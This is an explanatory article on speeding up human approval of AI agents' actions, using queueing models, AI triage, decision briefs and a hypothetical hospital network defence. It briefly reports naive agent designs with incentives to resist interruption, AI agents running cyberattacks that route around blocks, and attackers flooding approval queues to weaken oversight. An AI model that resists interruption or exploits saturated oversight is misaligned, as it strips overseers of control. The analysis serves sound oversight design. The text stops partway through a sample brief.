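# Speeding up human approval of AI actions: triage, decision briefs and pooled overseers

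## What approval latency is and where the time goes

Approval latency is the time from when an AI system is ready to ask for permission to when the approved action begins, including any time before someone opens the request. AI agents are systems that carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files, sending messages, paying bills and changing network settings. Developers often place an approval gate before the riskier steps, where the agent must stop until the overseer, a human with the authority to decide, approves or refuses. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers attach a gate to a single tool and gives the overseer three options: approve, edit or reject.

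### Why an AI would wait for a person

A deferential AI proposes an action and waits for someone with authority to answer before going further. Deference is part of a wider property that researchers call corrigibility, which also covers accepting correction and shutdown. *Abstract approval-direction*, an essay on Arbital by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes the aim as systems that behave conservatively given their limitations and respond to a user's instructions even when they judge that they have a better idea.

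AI agents do not defer to humans by default. An agent with a fixed goal usually achieves less of it after an interruption, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Soares and colleagues with showing in 2015 that naive designs often create incentives to resist interruption. Software outside the agent can enforce some of the deference that the agent's goals do not provide. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, ranks an instruction in the agent's prompt as the weakest kind of constraint. It ranks a tool that cannot run without clearance much higher, because the agent cannot bypass it.

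The reason to accept the wait for human approval is that an AI can make errors it cannot detect itself. A model specification (a document that sets out how a model should behave) in *SIGMA* (2026) explains that training may leave a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without the model being aware of them. Such a model could be as confident in a bad action as in a good one, so people cannot rely on its confidence to decide whether an action should go ahead. Testing before release is not enough either. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to a system built to be flexible, and that some of its mistakes are costly or irreversible. They conclude that people have to judge an agent's actions while it is running.

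Whoever approves an AI's actions has power over it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that people who can correct a system can also redirect it from broadly beneficial goals to private ones. A hospital or bank that requires human approval still has to decide whom it trusts to give it.

Human approval takes time, and how much the delay matters depends on the action. A newsletter can go out an hour late, but an infection on a computer may spread in that hour. *SARC* formalizes this with a reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo the action without compounding cost, and treats human approval as structurally too slow once the expected wait exceeds that window. If no operator can answer in time, the framework requires the action to be refused by default. Refusal is plainly the cautious choice for a payment, but much less clearly so for a defensive action, because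 it leaves the attacker at work.

### Approval, veto and audit

Approval is one of several ways for a human to check an AI's action. With approval, the action doesn't start until a human says yes. With a veto, the action starts, and a human watching it can stop it. With an audit, a human reviews the record afterwards and can change only what happens next. *SARC* places automatic checks at the same three points (before, during and after the action) and sends whatever they flag to a human operator.

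If the human is asleep, an AI that needs approval has to wait, while one subject only to a veto can carry on. An organisation could therefore cut its approval latency to zero immediately by switching to vetoes, but the AI would then make the decisions and staff would correct them. Shortening the wait while a human still decides is harder, and it starts with finding out where the time goes.

### The stages of the wait

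A request passes through six stages. The AI prepares it by collecting the evidence and setting out the proposed action. The system sends a notification, and some time later a person notices it. The request then queues if that person is busy with others. The overseer reads the case, decides, and, if the overseer approves, the system executes the action. Delays at different stages need different fixes. A louder alarm can get a request noticed sooner, for example, but it won't shorten a long queue or speed up a slow script at the end. The deciding stage can also take almost no time because the overseer is rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have led to a refusal.

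Measuring only the total time does not show which steps cause the delay. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists approval latency among the evidence that human approval works. For cases where an agent hands control to a person, it adds the time to acknowledgment, the time to competent control (a person may acknowledge an alert long before understanding it) and the actions taken during the delay. In computer security, *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) uses the term "stage clocks" for timing each step separately. It gives the example of an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run nonprofit. On 21 September 2026, attackers entered the institute's ticketing system, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. Detection took 19 minutes. The first response took 19 hours, during which the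 team worked out a containment plan, and containment took another nine, so instant detection would have saved only 19 minutes out of more than 28 hours.

Latency also differs from throughput, the number of requests that a team settles per hour. An overseer who answers eight requests in one sitting at the end of each hour has the same throughput as one who answers each as it comes in, but the requests wait much longer on average. The two measures can even move in opposite directions. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a human team whose tasks arrive at random, with an AI that drafts answers and a person who checks them. Under some conditions, the AI reduces the average human time per task but lengthens the average wait across the workflow. Part of the added wait in the model comes from rework, because errors that escape the check create new work for the same people.

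### How fast attackers move

The acceptable wait for approval depends on what can happen in the meantime. In network defence, the usual measure is breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first computer it compromises to another on the network. After breakout, defenders who had only one machine to clean may have to search every machine on the network.

The security company CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives an average of 29 minutes in 2025 for eCrime, meaning criminal rather than state-backed intrusions. The averages for the previous four years were 98, 84, 62 and 48 minutes. The fastest breakout of 2025 took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks and draws its numbers from intrusions its own teams observed, so the exact averages deserve some caution. The downward trend is easier to trust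 because other vendors describe it too. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, reports Microsoft's finding that AI has shortened the search for credentials, movement between machines and data theft from days to minutes. Vendors' figures for individual cases differ more. According to Columbus, the fastest cases seen by Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, took 72 minutes from first access to data theft, while CrowdStrike's report contains one in which the theft began within about four minutes.

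A 2026 average may never appear, because CrowdStrike is moving away from the measure. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, said "Breakout time is over" in a September keynote excerpted in CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026). He also used the keynote to launch a CrowdStrike product for AI-driven defence, which is a reason to discount the rhetoric a little, but there are concrete cases behind it. In August CrowdStrike (2026) described an intrusion that went from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes. Columbus reports an estimate by Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the company, that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. Amazon watched an AI agent complete a full attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds on one of the decoy systems it runs to attract attackers.

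*CrowdStrike finds AI agents running autonomous cyberattacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes one of the new cases, at a healthcare organisation in Argentina. An AI agent tried to move through the network with credentials until a firewall or access control blocked it. It then found another route through a database server, reached a domain controller (the machine that manages logins for a whole network) and took five password hashes. The whole process lasted about 20 minutes and needed no further human guidance.

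Rapid7, another security vendor, finds that people still run most of the attacks it tracks and that attackers have adopted AI agents more slowly than the technology allows. So 29 minutes is a reasonable benchmark for an ordinary criminal intrusion in 2025, but probably too long for one run by an AI agent.

### A hospital under attack

In a hypothetical case, an AI defending a hospital's network finds signs of an intruder on several servers and asks to isolate them, which means cutting their connections to everything else. Isolation stops the attack if the AI is right, but if it is wrong, doctors may lose access to records or lab results in the middle of a shift. The hospital therefore wants a human to approve the action first.

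The hospital has several overseers, each with a separate queue. A request stays in its queue even when another overseer is idle, which a shared queue would prevent. Each overseer receives 8 requests an hour, most of them routine, and needs 6 minutes for each. The calculation leaves out the seconds the AI takes to prepare its request and carry out the answer.

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the notification | 2 minutes |
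| Queueing | 24 minutes |
| Reading and deciding | 6 minutes |
| Total approval latency | 32 minutes |

The approval arrives three minutes after the average intruder of 2025 has broken out. The hospital's actual delay is longer, because breakout time is measured from the intruder's first foothold, while approval latency is measured only from when the AI is ready to ask for approval. If the AI needs five minutes to detect the intrusion, 24 minutes are left before breakout for everything else.

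A few years ago, CrowdStrike recommended detecting an intrusion within one minute, investigating it within ten and remedying it within sixty. The hospital's 32-minute approval would have fitted inside that hour, but Meyers told Columbus that the rule is now "kind of dead".

### Why the queue takes most of the time

Three quarters of the hospital's latency is queueing delay, because requests arrive irregularly. Each overseer gets eight requests an hour at six minutes each, which fills 48 minutes and leaves 12 free. But overseers can't use free time to get ahead on later requests, and when three arrive together, two have to wait.

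Queueing theory, the branch of probability that deals with waiting lines, gives the size of the effect. Write $\lambda$ for the arrival rate, here 8 requests an hour, and $\mu$ for the service rate, the number an overseer could settle in an hour of uninterrupted work, here 10. The utilisation $\rho = \lambda/\mu$ is the share of working time that requests take up, here 0.8. For a single overseer the average wait in the queue is

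$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{\mu - \lambda} = \frac{0.8}{10 - 8} = 0.4 \text{ hours} = 24 \text{ minutes}.$$

In this model the average number of requests with the overseer, counting the one under review, is $\rho/(1-\rho)$, which is 4 at a utilisation of 0.8. A new request therefore has four others ahead of it on average, and each takes six minutes, which accounts for the 24-minute wait.

As the arrival rate approaches the service rate, the gap between them in the denominator shrinks towards zero and the wait grows without limit. With the review time held at six minutes, the hospital's waits would be as follows.

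| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Average queueing delay | Total latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 114 minutes | 122 minutes |
| 9.9 | 99% | 594 minutes | 602 minutes |

Going from 8 to 9 requests an hour nearly doubles the latency, and at 10 the queue never stabilizes. Keeping everyone busy, which is ordinarily good staffing practice, is therefore a poor policy for approval gates. The rule for what goes to a human also has to take into account how many overseers there are, a link *SARC* emphasizes, because a more cautious rule sends them more cases and slows down every case, including the urgent ones.

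The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary in a particular way, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average wait would fall to 12 minutes. Bursts of requests make the wait longer. A standard approximation multiplies the 24 minutes by the average of two numbers, one for the irregularity of arrivals and one for that of review times, both equal to 1 in the basic model. If the first rises to 3, the wait doubles to 48 minutes. An intrusion is likely to cause a burst, since one attacker can set off many alerts within a few minutes, so the hospital's 24-minute estimate is probably too low for the periods when the wait matters most.

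Waits also vary a good deal around their average. In the basic model, with requests taken in order of arrival, the total time for queueing and review follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 minutes. With the two minutes for noticing added, about 41 per cent of requests take longer than 29 minutes, and one in ten takes longer than 71. One request in five arrives when its overseer is free. These requests still take about eight minutes on average, which is fast enough for the average intruder of 2025 but far too slow for the one who broke out in 27 seconds.

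## AI triage: which requests reach a human, and in what order

Queueing takes 24 of the hospital's 32 minutes, so the queue is the first place to try to save time. An AI can shorten it in two ways, both called triage. Prioritising changes the order in which overseers take requests, but a human still decides every one. Filtering lets the AI decide some requests alone, so they never enter the queue. Either can get an urgent request answered sooner, but filtering does so partly by having humans make fewer decisions.

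When a filter approves a request, the action goes ahead without human approval. A filter that only refuses requests leaves every action subject to human approval, but the overseers may never learn that the AI dropped an action they would have wanted. Most filters for security alerts work like the refusing kind, in that they close an alert as harmless and nobody acts on it.

### The hospital's queue, filtered and reordered

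If a filter settles half of the hospital's requests, each overseer receives 4 an hour instead of 8, utilisation falls to 0.4, and the average wait becomes

$$W_q = \frac{0.4}{10 - 4} = 0.067 \text{ hours} = 4 \text{ minutes}.$$

The AI settles half the requests, which cuts the wait for the rest by five sixths because the overseer has far more spare time to absorb a cluster of arrivals. Total latency for the requests that still reach the overseer drops from 32 minutes to 12. The requests the AI settled have no approval latency, since nobody approved them. If a hospital counted them as zeros, it would report an average of 6 minutes that included cases no human saw, and those would make up half the total.

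The 4-minute figure also holds only if the filter removes typical requests, but a sensible filter removes the easy ones. Suppose the easy half take 3 minutes each to review and the hard half take 9, so the average is still 6. Removing the easy half then cuts the work by only a quarter. The remaining requests wait 13.5 minutes in the queue, and their total latency is 24.5 minutes, about twice the simple estimate.

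Now suppose the AI filters nothing but marks the most urgent tenth of requests, and overseers take those first without breaking off a review. An urgent request has to wait for the current review to end and for any urgent requests ahead of it. In the basic model a review already under way has another six minutes to run on average, and the overseer is busy 80 per cent of the time, so the expected remainder is 4.8 minutes. Urgent requests take up 8 per cent of the overseer's time, which gives

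$$W_{\text{urgent}} = \frac{4.8}{1 - 0.08} = 5.2 \text{ minutes}, \qquad W_{\text{routine}} = \frac{4.8}{(1 - 0.08)(1 - 0.8)} = 26.1 \text{ minutes}.$$

If urgent requests may interrupt a routine review, they wait only for one another, which takes about half a minute.

| Arrangement | Queueing delay, urgent | Queueing delay, routine | Human decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 24 minutes | 24 minutes | 8 |
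| AI settles half the requests | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 4 |
| Urgent tenth first, no interruptions | 5.2 minutes | 26.1 minutes | 8 |
| Urgent tenth first, with interruptions | 0.5 minutes | 26.6 minutes | 8 |

Reordering moves waiting time from urgent requests to routine ones, so the average over all requests stays at 24 minutes in both reordered queues. The change is still worthwhile here because, with interruptions allowed, a request to isolate a server has a total latency of about 8.5 minutes, less than with the filter, while routine requests each take under three minutes longer. This calculation optimistically assumes that an overseer can return to an interrupted case without rereading any of it.

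It also assumes that the AI correctly identifies urgent requests. If the AI misses one urgent request in five and marks a routine one as urgent instead, the missed requests wait 26.1 minutes on average, longer than they would with no triage, and the average wait for all urgent requests rises from 5.2 minutes to 9.4. Marking too many requests as urgent also delays the urgent ones. If the AI marks half of all requests as urgent, those wait 8 minutes and the rest wait 40.

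Prioritising leaves every decision with a human only while the overseers can keep up. At 12 requests an hour, each overseer falls behind by two an hour, and nobody ever reviews the lowest-ranked requests. The most urgent tenth would still wait less than seven minutes, so the people watching the important cases might not notice anything wrong. Under a rule like *SARC*'s, which refuses a request when nobody answers in time, the AI's ranking would then determine which requests are refused without human review.

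### Ranking by the cost of delay

Real requests differ in both urgency and review time. The standard way to weigh the two is the $c\mu$ rule (pronounced "c-mu"), where $c$ is the loss from each minute a request waits and $\mu$ is the rate at which an overseer can settle requests of that type. The overseer takes the request with the highest product $c\mu$. *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?* (Sun, Argon and Ziya, 2022) traces the proof that this order is optimal to work by Smith in 1956 and by Cox and Smith in 1961.

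The rule can put the less urgent request first. Suppose each minute of delay in isolating a hospital server causes 30 units of harm, and the request takes ten minutes to review. Each minute of delay in restoring a nurse's login causes 4 units, and that request takes one minute to review. Reviewing the isolation first delays the login by ten minutes and adds 40 units of harm, while reviewing the login first delays the isolation by one minute and adds 30. The login should therefore go first. The rule gives the same order, because harm per minute multiplied by reviews per hour is 4 × 60 = 240 for the login and 30 × 6 = 180 for the isolation.

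That result holds if the harm from waiting grows at a constant rate. During an intrusion it doesn't, because the harm may jump once the attacker reaches other machines. Sun and colleagues cite later proofs, by Van Mieghem in 1995 and by Mandelbaum and Stolyar in 2004, for a generalised rule that covers harm that accelerates. The rule ranks requests by how much harm another minute of waiting would add, given how long each has already waited, and is close to optimal in very busy systems.

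Both versions depend on the type of each waiting request, which an AI can only estimate. *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* (Argon and Ziya, 2009) models a service with two types of customer and an imperfect signal for each customer, the probability that they belong to the type that should go first. When waiting costs rose linearly with time, adding more priority classes always reduced the total cost, and serving customers strictly in order of the signal did better than any fixed number of classes. An AI that sorts requests into "high", "medium" and "low" therefore discards information it could use to order them.

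In their simulations, however, ranking by the signal did badly when the penalty for waiting grew as the square of the waiting time. Sorting requests into two simple classes did well, as did an extension of the generalised rule. Pure ranking probably did badly because it ignores waiting time, so a request with a low score can sit in the queue indefinitely while its penalty grows. The harm from delay also accelerates in a hospital under attack, so ranking by risk score alone is a poor choice there.

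Another way to handle uncertain labels is to give doubtful cases their own priority level. *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification*, a much older article, recommends placing customers whose type is too uncertain to call in a "mixed" group between the two priority classes. Arrival rates and service times determine the group's limits.

Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) prove in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* that applying the rule to an AI's labels as if they were true is suboptimal. Their corrected rule replaces each label's cost with a weighted average of the true costs of the requests given that label, with weights based on the classifier's past error rates. The hospital's AI misses one urgent request in five, and about 2.2 per cent of the requests it labels routine are urgent. If delay costs 100 a minute for an urgent request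 and 1 for a routine one, the average for requests labelled routine is about 3.2. A clearly recognisable type of request with a delay cost of 2 a minute would therefore go ahead of requests labelled routine under the original rule, but behind them under the corrected one.

The correction needs reliable error rates. Lee and colleagues warn that error rates estimated from past reviews may be misleading, because reviewers' records mostly cover cases that someone chose to send them.

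The harm from leaving a request waiting may also be unknown when it arrives and become clear soon afterwards. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues at Meta and two universities, 2025) illustrates this with social media posts that may break the rules. In each period one text and one video arrive, and reviewers have time for one post. An unreviewed text does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unreviewed video does 3 in its first period and then, with equal probability, either nothing more or 6 in each of the next four. Rules based on current harm and on expected total harm (15 against 10) both pick the video. But it is better to review the text and reconsider the video one period later, when half the videos will have turned out to do no further harm. In this example, that reduces the average harm per period from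 10 to 8.

In simulations with real YouTube view counts and invented probabilities of rule-breaking, a practical version of this method needed 11 to 20 per cent fewer reviewer hours than existing practice to prevent the same harm. The method works because waiting one more period does little harm. This is also true of some security alerts, since the reason for a login from an odd location may become clear within a minute. But a minute is too long to wait if an intruder can break out in 27 seconds.

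Sorting takes time. In Sun and colleagues' model, the same person sorts and serves, so sorting leaves less time for serving. Compared with sorting nobody, sorting everyone helped most when traffic was moderate. An AI that scores a request in a second takes none of the overseers' time and adds almost no delay, but an AI agent that searches logs for four minutes before ranking a request adds four minutes to its latency, nearly as much as the 5.2 minutes an urgent request then spends in the queue.

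### When to ask a human at all

*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) shows why the risk score above which a case goes to a person should change with the length of the review queue. Companies often keep this threshold fixed and let the AI's decision stand for every case below it. The paper's setting is again content moderation. For each new post, an AI decides whether to leave it up, whether to also send it to reviewers, and which post the reviewers should take next.

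A post that no human reviews carries the risk that the AI got it wrong, for as long as the post attracts readers. A post that does go to review carries the same risk, but only until a reviewer reaches it. Sending more posts to review therefore reduces the first loss and increases the second, because the queue grows. Their rule sends a post of type $k$ to a human only if

$$\beta \, r_k \, \ell_k \ \ge\ Q_k,$$

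where $r_k$ is the expected loss per period from leaving the AI's decision unchecked, $\ell_k$ is the post's lifetime in periods, $Q_k$ is the number of posts of that type already waiting, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. With a single type of post and a lifetime of 100 periods, the recommended $\beta$ is 0.1. If an unchecked decision loses 0.5 per period, the left side is 5, and the AI keeps asking until more than five posts are waiting. For a post it is surer about, with an expected loss of 0.1, it stops asking once more than one is waiting.

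Lykouris and Weng test the alternatives on a simple case in which one post arrives every period and the reviewers finish one every two periods on average. An AI that never requests review leaves the reviewers idle. An AI that always requests it makes the queue grow until posts expire before anyone sees them. A fixed threshold can be as bad as never requesting review, because every post might fall just on the wrong side of it. Under all three policies, the average loss beyond an idealised benchmark can grow in proportion to the posts' lifetime, whereas under the queue-dependent rule it grows only with the square root of that lifetime.

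Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a similar rule for language models that answer questions with human experts in reserve. The system should ask an expert whenever the model's expected accuracy is below a threshold

$$\tau(b) = 1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_e},$$

where $b$ is the number of questions already waiting, $c_e$ is the cost of a wrong answer, and $M(b)$ is the full cost of asking, including the delay that one more question inflicts on later ones. As the queue lengthens, $M(b)$ rises and the threshold falls. In their main experiments a wrong answer cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and each round of waiting cost 0.03. Their formula then puts the highest possible threshold at about 0.69, so the best policy would never refer an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being right, even if the experts had nothing to do. When the queue reached its limit of eight,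 every answer went out unchecked.

This logic suits an approval gate less well than it suits moderation. A moderated post is already up or down while it waits, and a human can reverse the AI's choice later, but isolating a server in the middle of a shift can do harm that reversing it later won't undo. If the threshold falls as the queue grows, the AI acts alone most often when the overseers are busiest, which is during an attack. An intruder who can set off false alarms could fill the queue on purpose and so reduce human scrutiny. Lee and colleagues name coordinated flooding as a limit of their model, and *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene among the failures that concern AI safety researchers. A hospital could let the threshold move only for actions that its staff can undo quickly,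 and accept the wait for the others.

Filters' mistakes can also go undetected, because the system gets feedback on the AI's accuracy only when an expert reviews a case. Saketos and colleagues show how this can lock in an error. After a few lucky answers on some kind of question, a simple running average makes the AI look reliable, so the system stops asking experts about such questions and no later review can correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of accuracy and asks more often where it has few checked cases.

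Lykouris and Weng give a starker example, in which 95 per cent of videos and half of texts are harmful. Because the queue of texts is always longer, a seemingly reasonable scheduling rule never assigns a video to a reviewer. The AI therefore gets no data on videos, has no reason to think they are harmful, and leaves them all up.

The AI's own confidence can't replace checking. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by generating 20 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. On a set of medical exam questions, when all 20 answers agreed, a small open model was right 79 per cent of the time and a smaller one 68 per cent. On those questions, a filter that trusted such scores without checking them had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best method that learned from reviews. Stronger models may well be better calibrated, but a hospital could confirm that for its own cases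 only by having people review requests that the filter would have settled. Both papers also assume that the human is always right, however long the queue, while models of reviewer fatigue do not.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on AI triage with professional reviewers. It reports Microsoft's trial of an agent that the company sells, which sorts the suspicious emails that employees report. As in an approval queue, an AI assesses each case and a human gives the verdict.

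Microsoft recruited 167 outside security analysts and gave each of them 25 emails to classify as malicious or not. The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which experts judged 11 to be malicious. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- 52 worked through the emails in random order with no mention of AI.
- 56 saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, together with the agent's verdict on every email and a short explanation. They also knew roughly how accurate the agent was: 80 per cent for its malicious verdicts and 95 per cent for the others.
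- 59 got the same order as the informed group but no verdicts, explanations or mention of AI.

Pay depended on both speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a threat earned four times as many points as correctly clearing an email. The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes to study how analysts handled them. In every queue, one harmless email had a verdict of malicious and one malicious email had a verdict of harmless, each with a plausible justification. Only the informed group saw these verdicts.

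For the headline result, Bono calculated that the informed analysts would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group if the agent had closed every email it judged harmless and left the analysts only the rest, which is how Microsoft's product works. In the trial itself, all the analysts went through all 25 emails. He attributed 83 per cent of the gain to removing the emails judged harmless and 17 per cent to the verdicts and explanations.

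Most of the speed-up therefore comes from the filter. When 12 per cent of emails are malicious, an analyst who reads everything reads eight or nine emails for each threat, whereas every email that a perfect filter passes on is a threat. The gain of 6.5 also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, as was the case on those 93 emails. In Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples, close to 80 per cent of flagged emails were malicious, and the agent flagged close to 80 per cent of malicious emails. At that level of accuracy the gain is still large, but it falls to 5.0, or to 3.1 if a fifth of the emails are malicious.

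The planted mistakes show how the agent's verdicts changed the analysts' own.

| Email and the agent's verdict | Informed analysts | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged: analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared: analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged: analyst called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared: analyst called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

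The last row matters most for oversight. Analysts who could see the agent's all-clear missed 46 per cent of the threats it had wrongly cleared, while the control group, who judged the same kind of email unaided, missed 17 per cent. Each analyst saw one such email, so about 26 of 56 people missed the threat in the first group and about 9 of 52 in the control group, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. The verdict may not be the only cause, because the informed group also saw these emails late, among those the agent had cleared, while the control group saw them in random order. The third group, which had the reordered queue but no verdicts, could separate the two effects, but Bono doesn't report how often it missed these threats.

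In the abstract, Bono writes that the analysts "were not prone to rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". The evidence for this is reasonable. The informed group spent 53 per cent more time on each malicious email and was not detectably more likely to accept a false alarm, although with one false alarm per analyst the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the discussion, he drops the word "malicious" and writes that analysts do not simply "rubber stamp" agent verdicts. The 46 per cent figure contradicts this broader claim, or is at least very hard to reconcile with it. Experiments on anchoring would also lead one to expect such a result.

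Bono instead argues from the same figures that the agent may as well close the emails it clears, because analysts tend to agree with its all-clears anyway and showing them those emails wastes their time. This would save time, and the agent's verdicts did help the informed analysts raise far fewer false alarms on harmless emails. But those analysts still caught 54 per cent of the threats the agent had wrongly cleared. If the agent flags 80 per cent of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88 per cent of those, together they catch about 70 per cent of all threats. The trial's figures imply that informed analysts would have raised this to about 81 per cent by reading the cleared emails as well. Whether the extra eleven percentage points justify the reading time depends on how much harm a missed threat would do, and in a hospital network it could do a great deal.

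Analysts in the control group, who saw no verdict from the agent, caught 83 per cent of the threats it had missed. This suggests that an organisation could also send reviewers a random sample of cleared cases, mixed with flagged ones, and withhold the verdict on all of them so that its absence doesn't reveal which were cleared. The reviews would be slower, but they would catch some of the filter's mistakes and provide the error rates needed to apply Lee and colleagues' rule.

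### What alert filters miss

Network alerts are harder for an AI to triage than phishing emails because it has to find other records to make sense of them. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested AI filters on this task in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a network under attack and took 1,247 alerts from it, 225 of which belonged to the attack. They let AI agents search the logs before closing each alert or passing it to an analyst. They tried five common ways of organising the agent's reasoning, all with the same underlying model. The best of the five closed 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts as harmless, and the worst closed 70.2 per cent.

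The investigation records show that the agents tended to treat an empty search result as evidence of innocence. When a search returned nothing, four of the five approaches closed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts. Asking the agent to review its own conclusion made the results worse. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 but overturned 132.

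Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second argues against it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third judges between them. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1 per cent) and sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts. At the hospital, a filter that passed on the same share of requests would cut the queueing delay to about one minute, if those requests took no longer to review than the average request.

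The 3.1 per cent figure probably makes the system look better than it is. The team designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from just two detection rules, both triggered by an attacker scanning a web server. Only two alerts concerned the attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine, which is much closer to the point when a hospital would want to cut a server off.

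## Decision briefs: summaries, options and recommendations

The hospital's overseers take about six minutes to read and decide on each request. A decision brief, the prepared account of a case, can shorten that time. This also shortens the queue, because overseers get to the next request sooner.

### What a brief contains

A decision brief should first tell a hurried overseer what the AI proposes to do, and to which systems or people. It should then give the evidence for and against the action, the AI's confidence, the alternatives, and how easily staff could reverse the action. It should also state the deadline and the default, meaning what happens if nobody answers. The default is easy to leave out, but it matters because a slow answer can amount to a decision. If the system refuses unanswered requests, an overseer who takes time to find out more may refuse one by accident.

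In a survey of agent safety practices published with the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a proposed standard called the Minimal Explanation Packet. It contains a summary of the agent's plan, a record of what the agent's tools received and returned, and indicators of whether the agent followed policy. This explains the agent's behaviour, but an overseer with ten minutes to decide would also need to know the alternatives and the default.

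### How much a brief settles in advance

Briefs differ in how much of the thinking the AI has already done.

| Type of brief | What the AI has done | What the overseer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Organised evidence | Collected the records and put them in order | Interpret them, work out the options and choose |
| Summary | Interpreted the records and picked out what matters | Work out the options and choose |
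| List of options | Worked out the possible actions | Choose |
| One recommendation | Chosen an action | Accept, change or refuse it |

These types fit a standard model of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four kinds of work a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Organising evidence automates the first, and summarising it automates the second. The model's scale for automating decisions has ten levels. At level 1 the human gets no help. The machine offers a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, which is how an approval gate with a recommendation works. Level 6 gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level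 10 the machine acts without regard to the human.

The scale describes who does what, but it is less useful for predicting how well people will do it. Jamieson and Skraaning accept a critic's point that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. For example, two overseers at level 5 can get the same recommendation, and one may examine it while the other approves it without checking.

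An AI may deliver most of the possible time savings without making a recommendation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen months of fieldwork in a large university's security operations centre, the team that watches its networks for intruders. The researchers, two of whom worked there as analysts, found that analysts spent much of a shift copying values between tools and only a small fraction of it on judgement. They built an AI companion that gathers the evidence and drafts a report, while the analyst makes the decision. They estimate that it saved its heaviest users 30 to 50 per cent of the time per case, though this is rough because it relies on analysts' own reports of how long manual work takes.

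### Reading time

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. At the average speed, a 1,200-word case file takes about five minutes, a 240-word brief one minute, and a 40-word brief ten seconds. At 175 words a minute, the same texts take about seven minutes, 82 seconds and 14 seconds. Log entries and server names probably slow all readers down.

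If the hospital's overseers currently read 1,200 words and then think for a minute, that accounts for their six minutes. The table changes only the length of the text and keeps the minute of thought, the two minutes it takes to notice the notification and the eight requests an hour the same.

| Length | Reading and deciding | Queueing delay | Total latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 words | 6 minutes | 24 minutes | 32 minutes |
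| 240 words | 2 minutes | 0.7 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| 40 words | 1.2 minutes | 0.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

Cutting the text from 1,200 words to 240 saves 27 minutes, mostly because the queue nearly disappears. Cutting it further to 40 words saves just over a minute more, so for this hospital the second cut is worth making only if it removes almost nothing of value.

### The hospital's request at two lengths

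Here is the request to isolate the servers in 240 words.

> Request: Disconnect servers A, B and C from the hospital network. Server A holds lab results, B handles pharmacy orders, and C stores old scans.
>
> Evidence for: At 02:10 an administrator account logged in to C from an unfamiliar address and copied its password file. Six minutes later the same account logged in to A and B.
>
> Evidence against: The account belongs to a contractor with maintenance booked on A and B tonight. Neither server shows anything unusual apart from the login. The contractor has not answered the phone.
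>
> Confidence that an intruder controls each server: 85 per cent for C, 40 per cent each for A and B.
>
> Alternatives: (1) Disconnect only C and disable the account. Lab results and pharmacy orders would keep working, but an intruder with other stolen passwords could continue on A or B. (2) Disable the account and disconnect nothing. This would leave any malicious program running on C.
>
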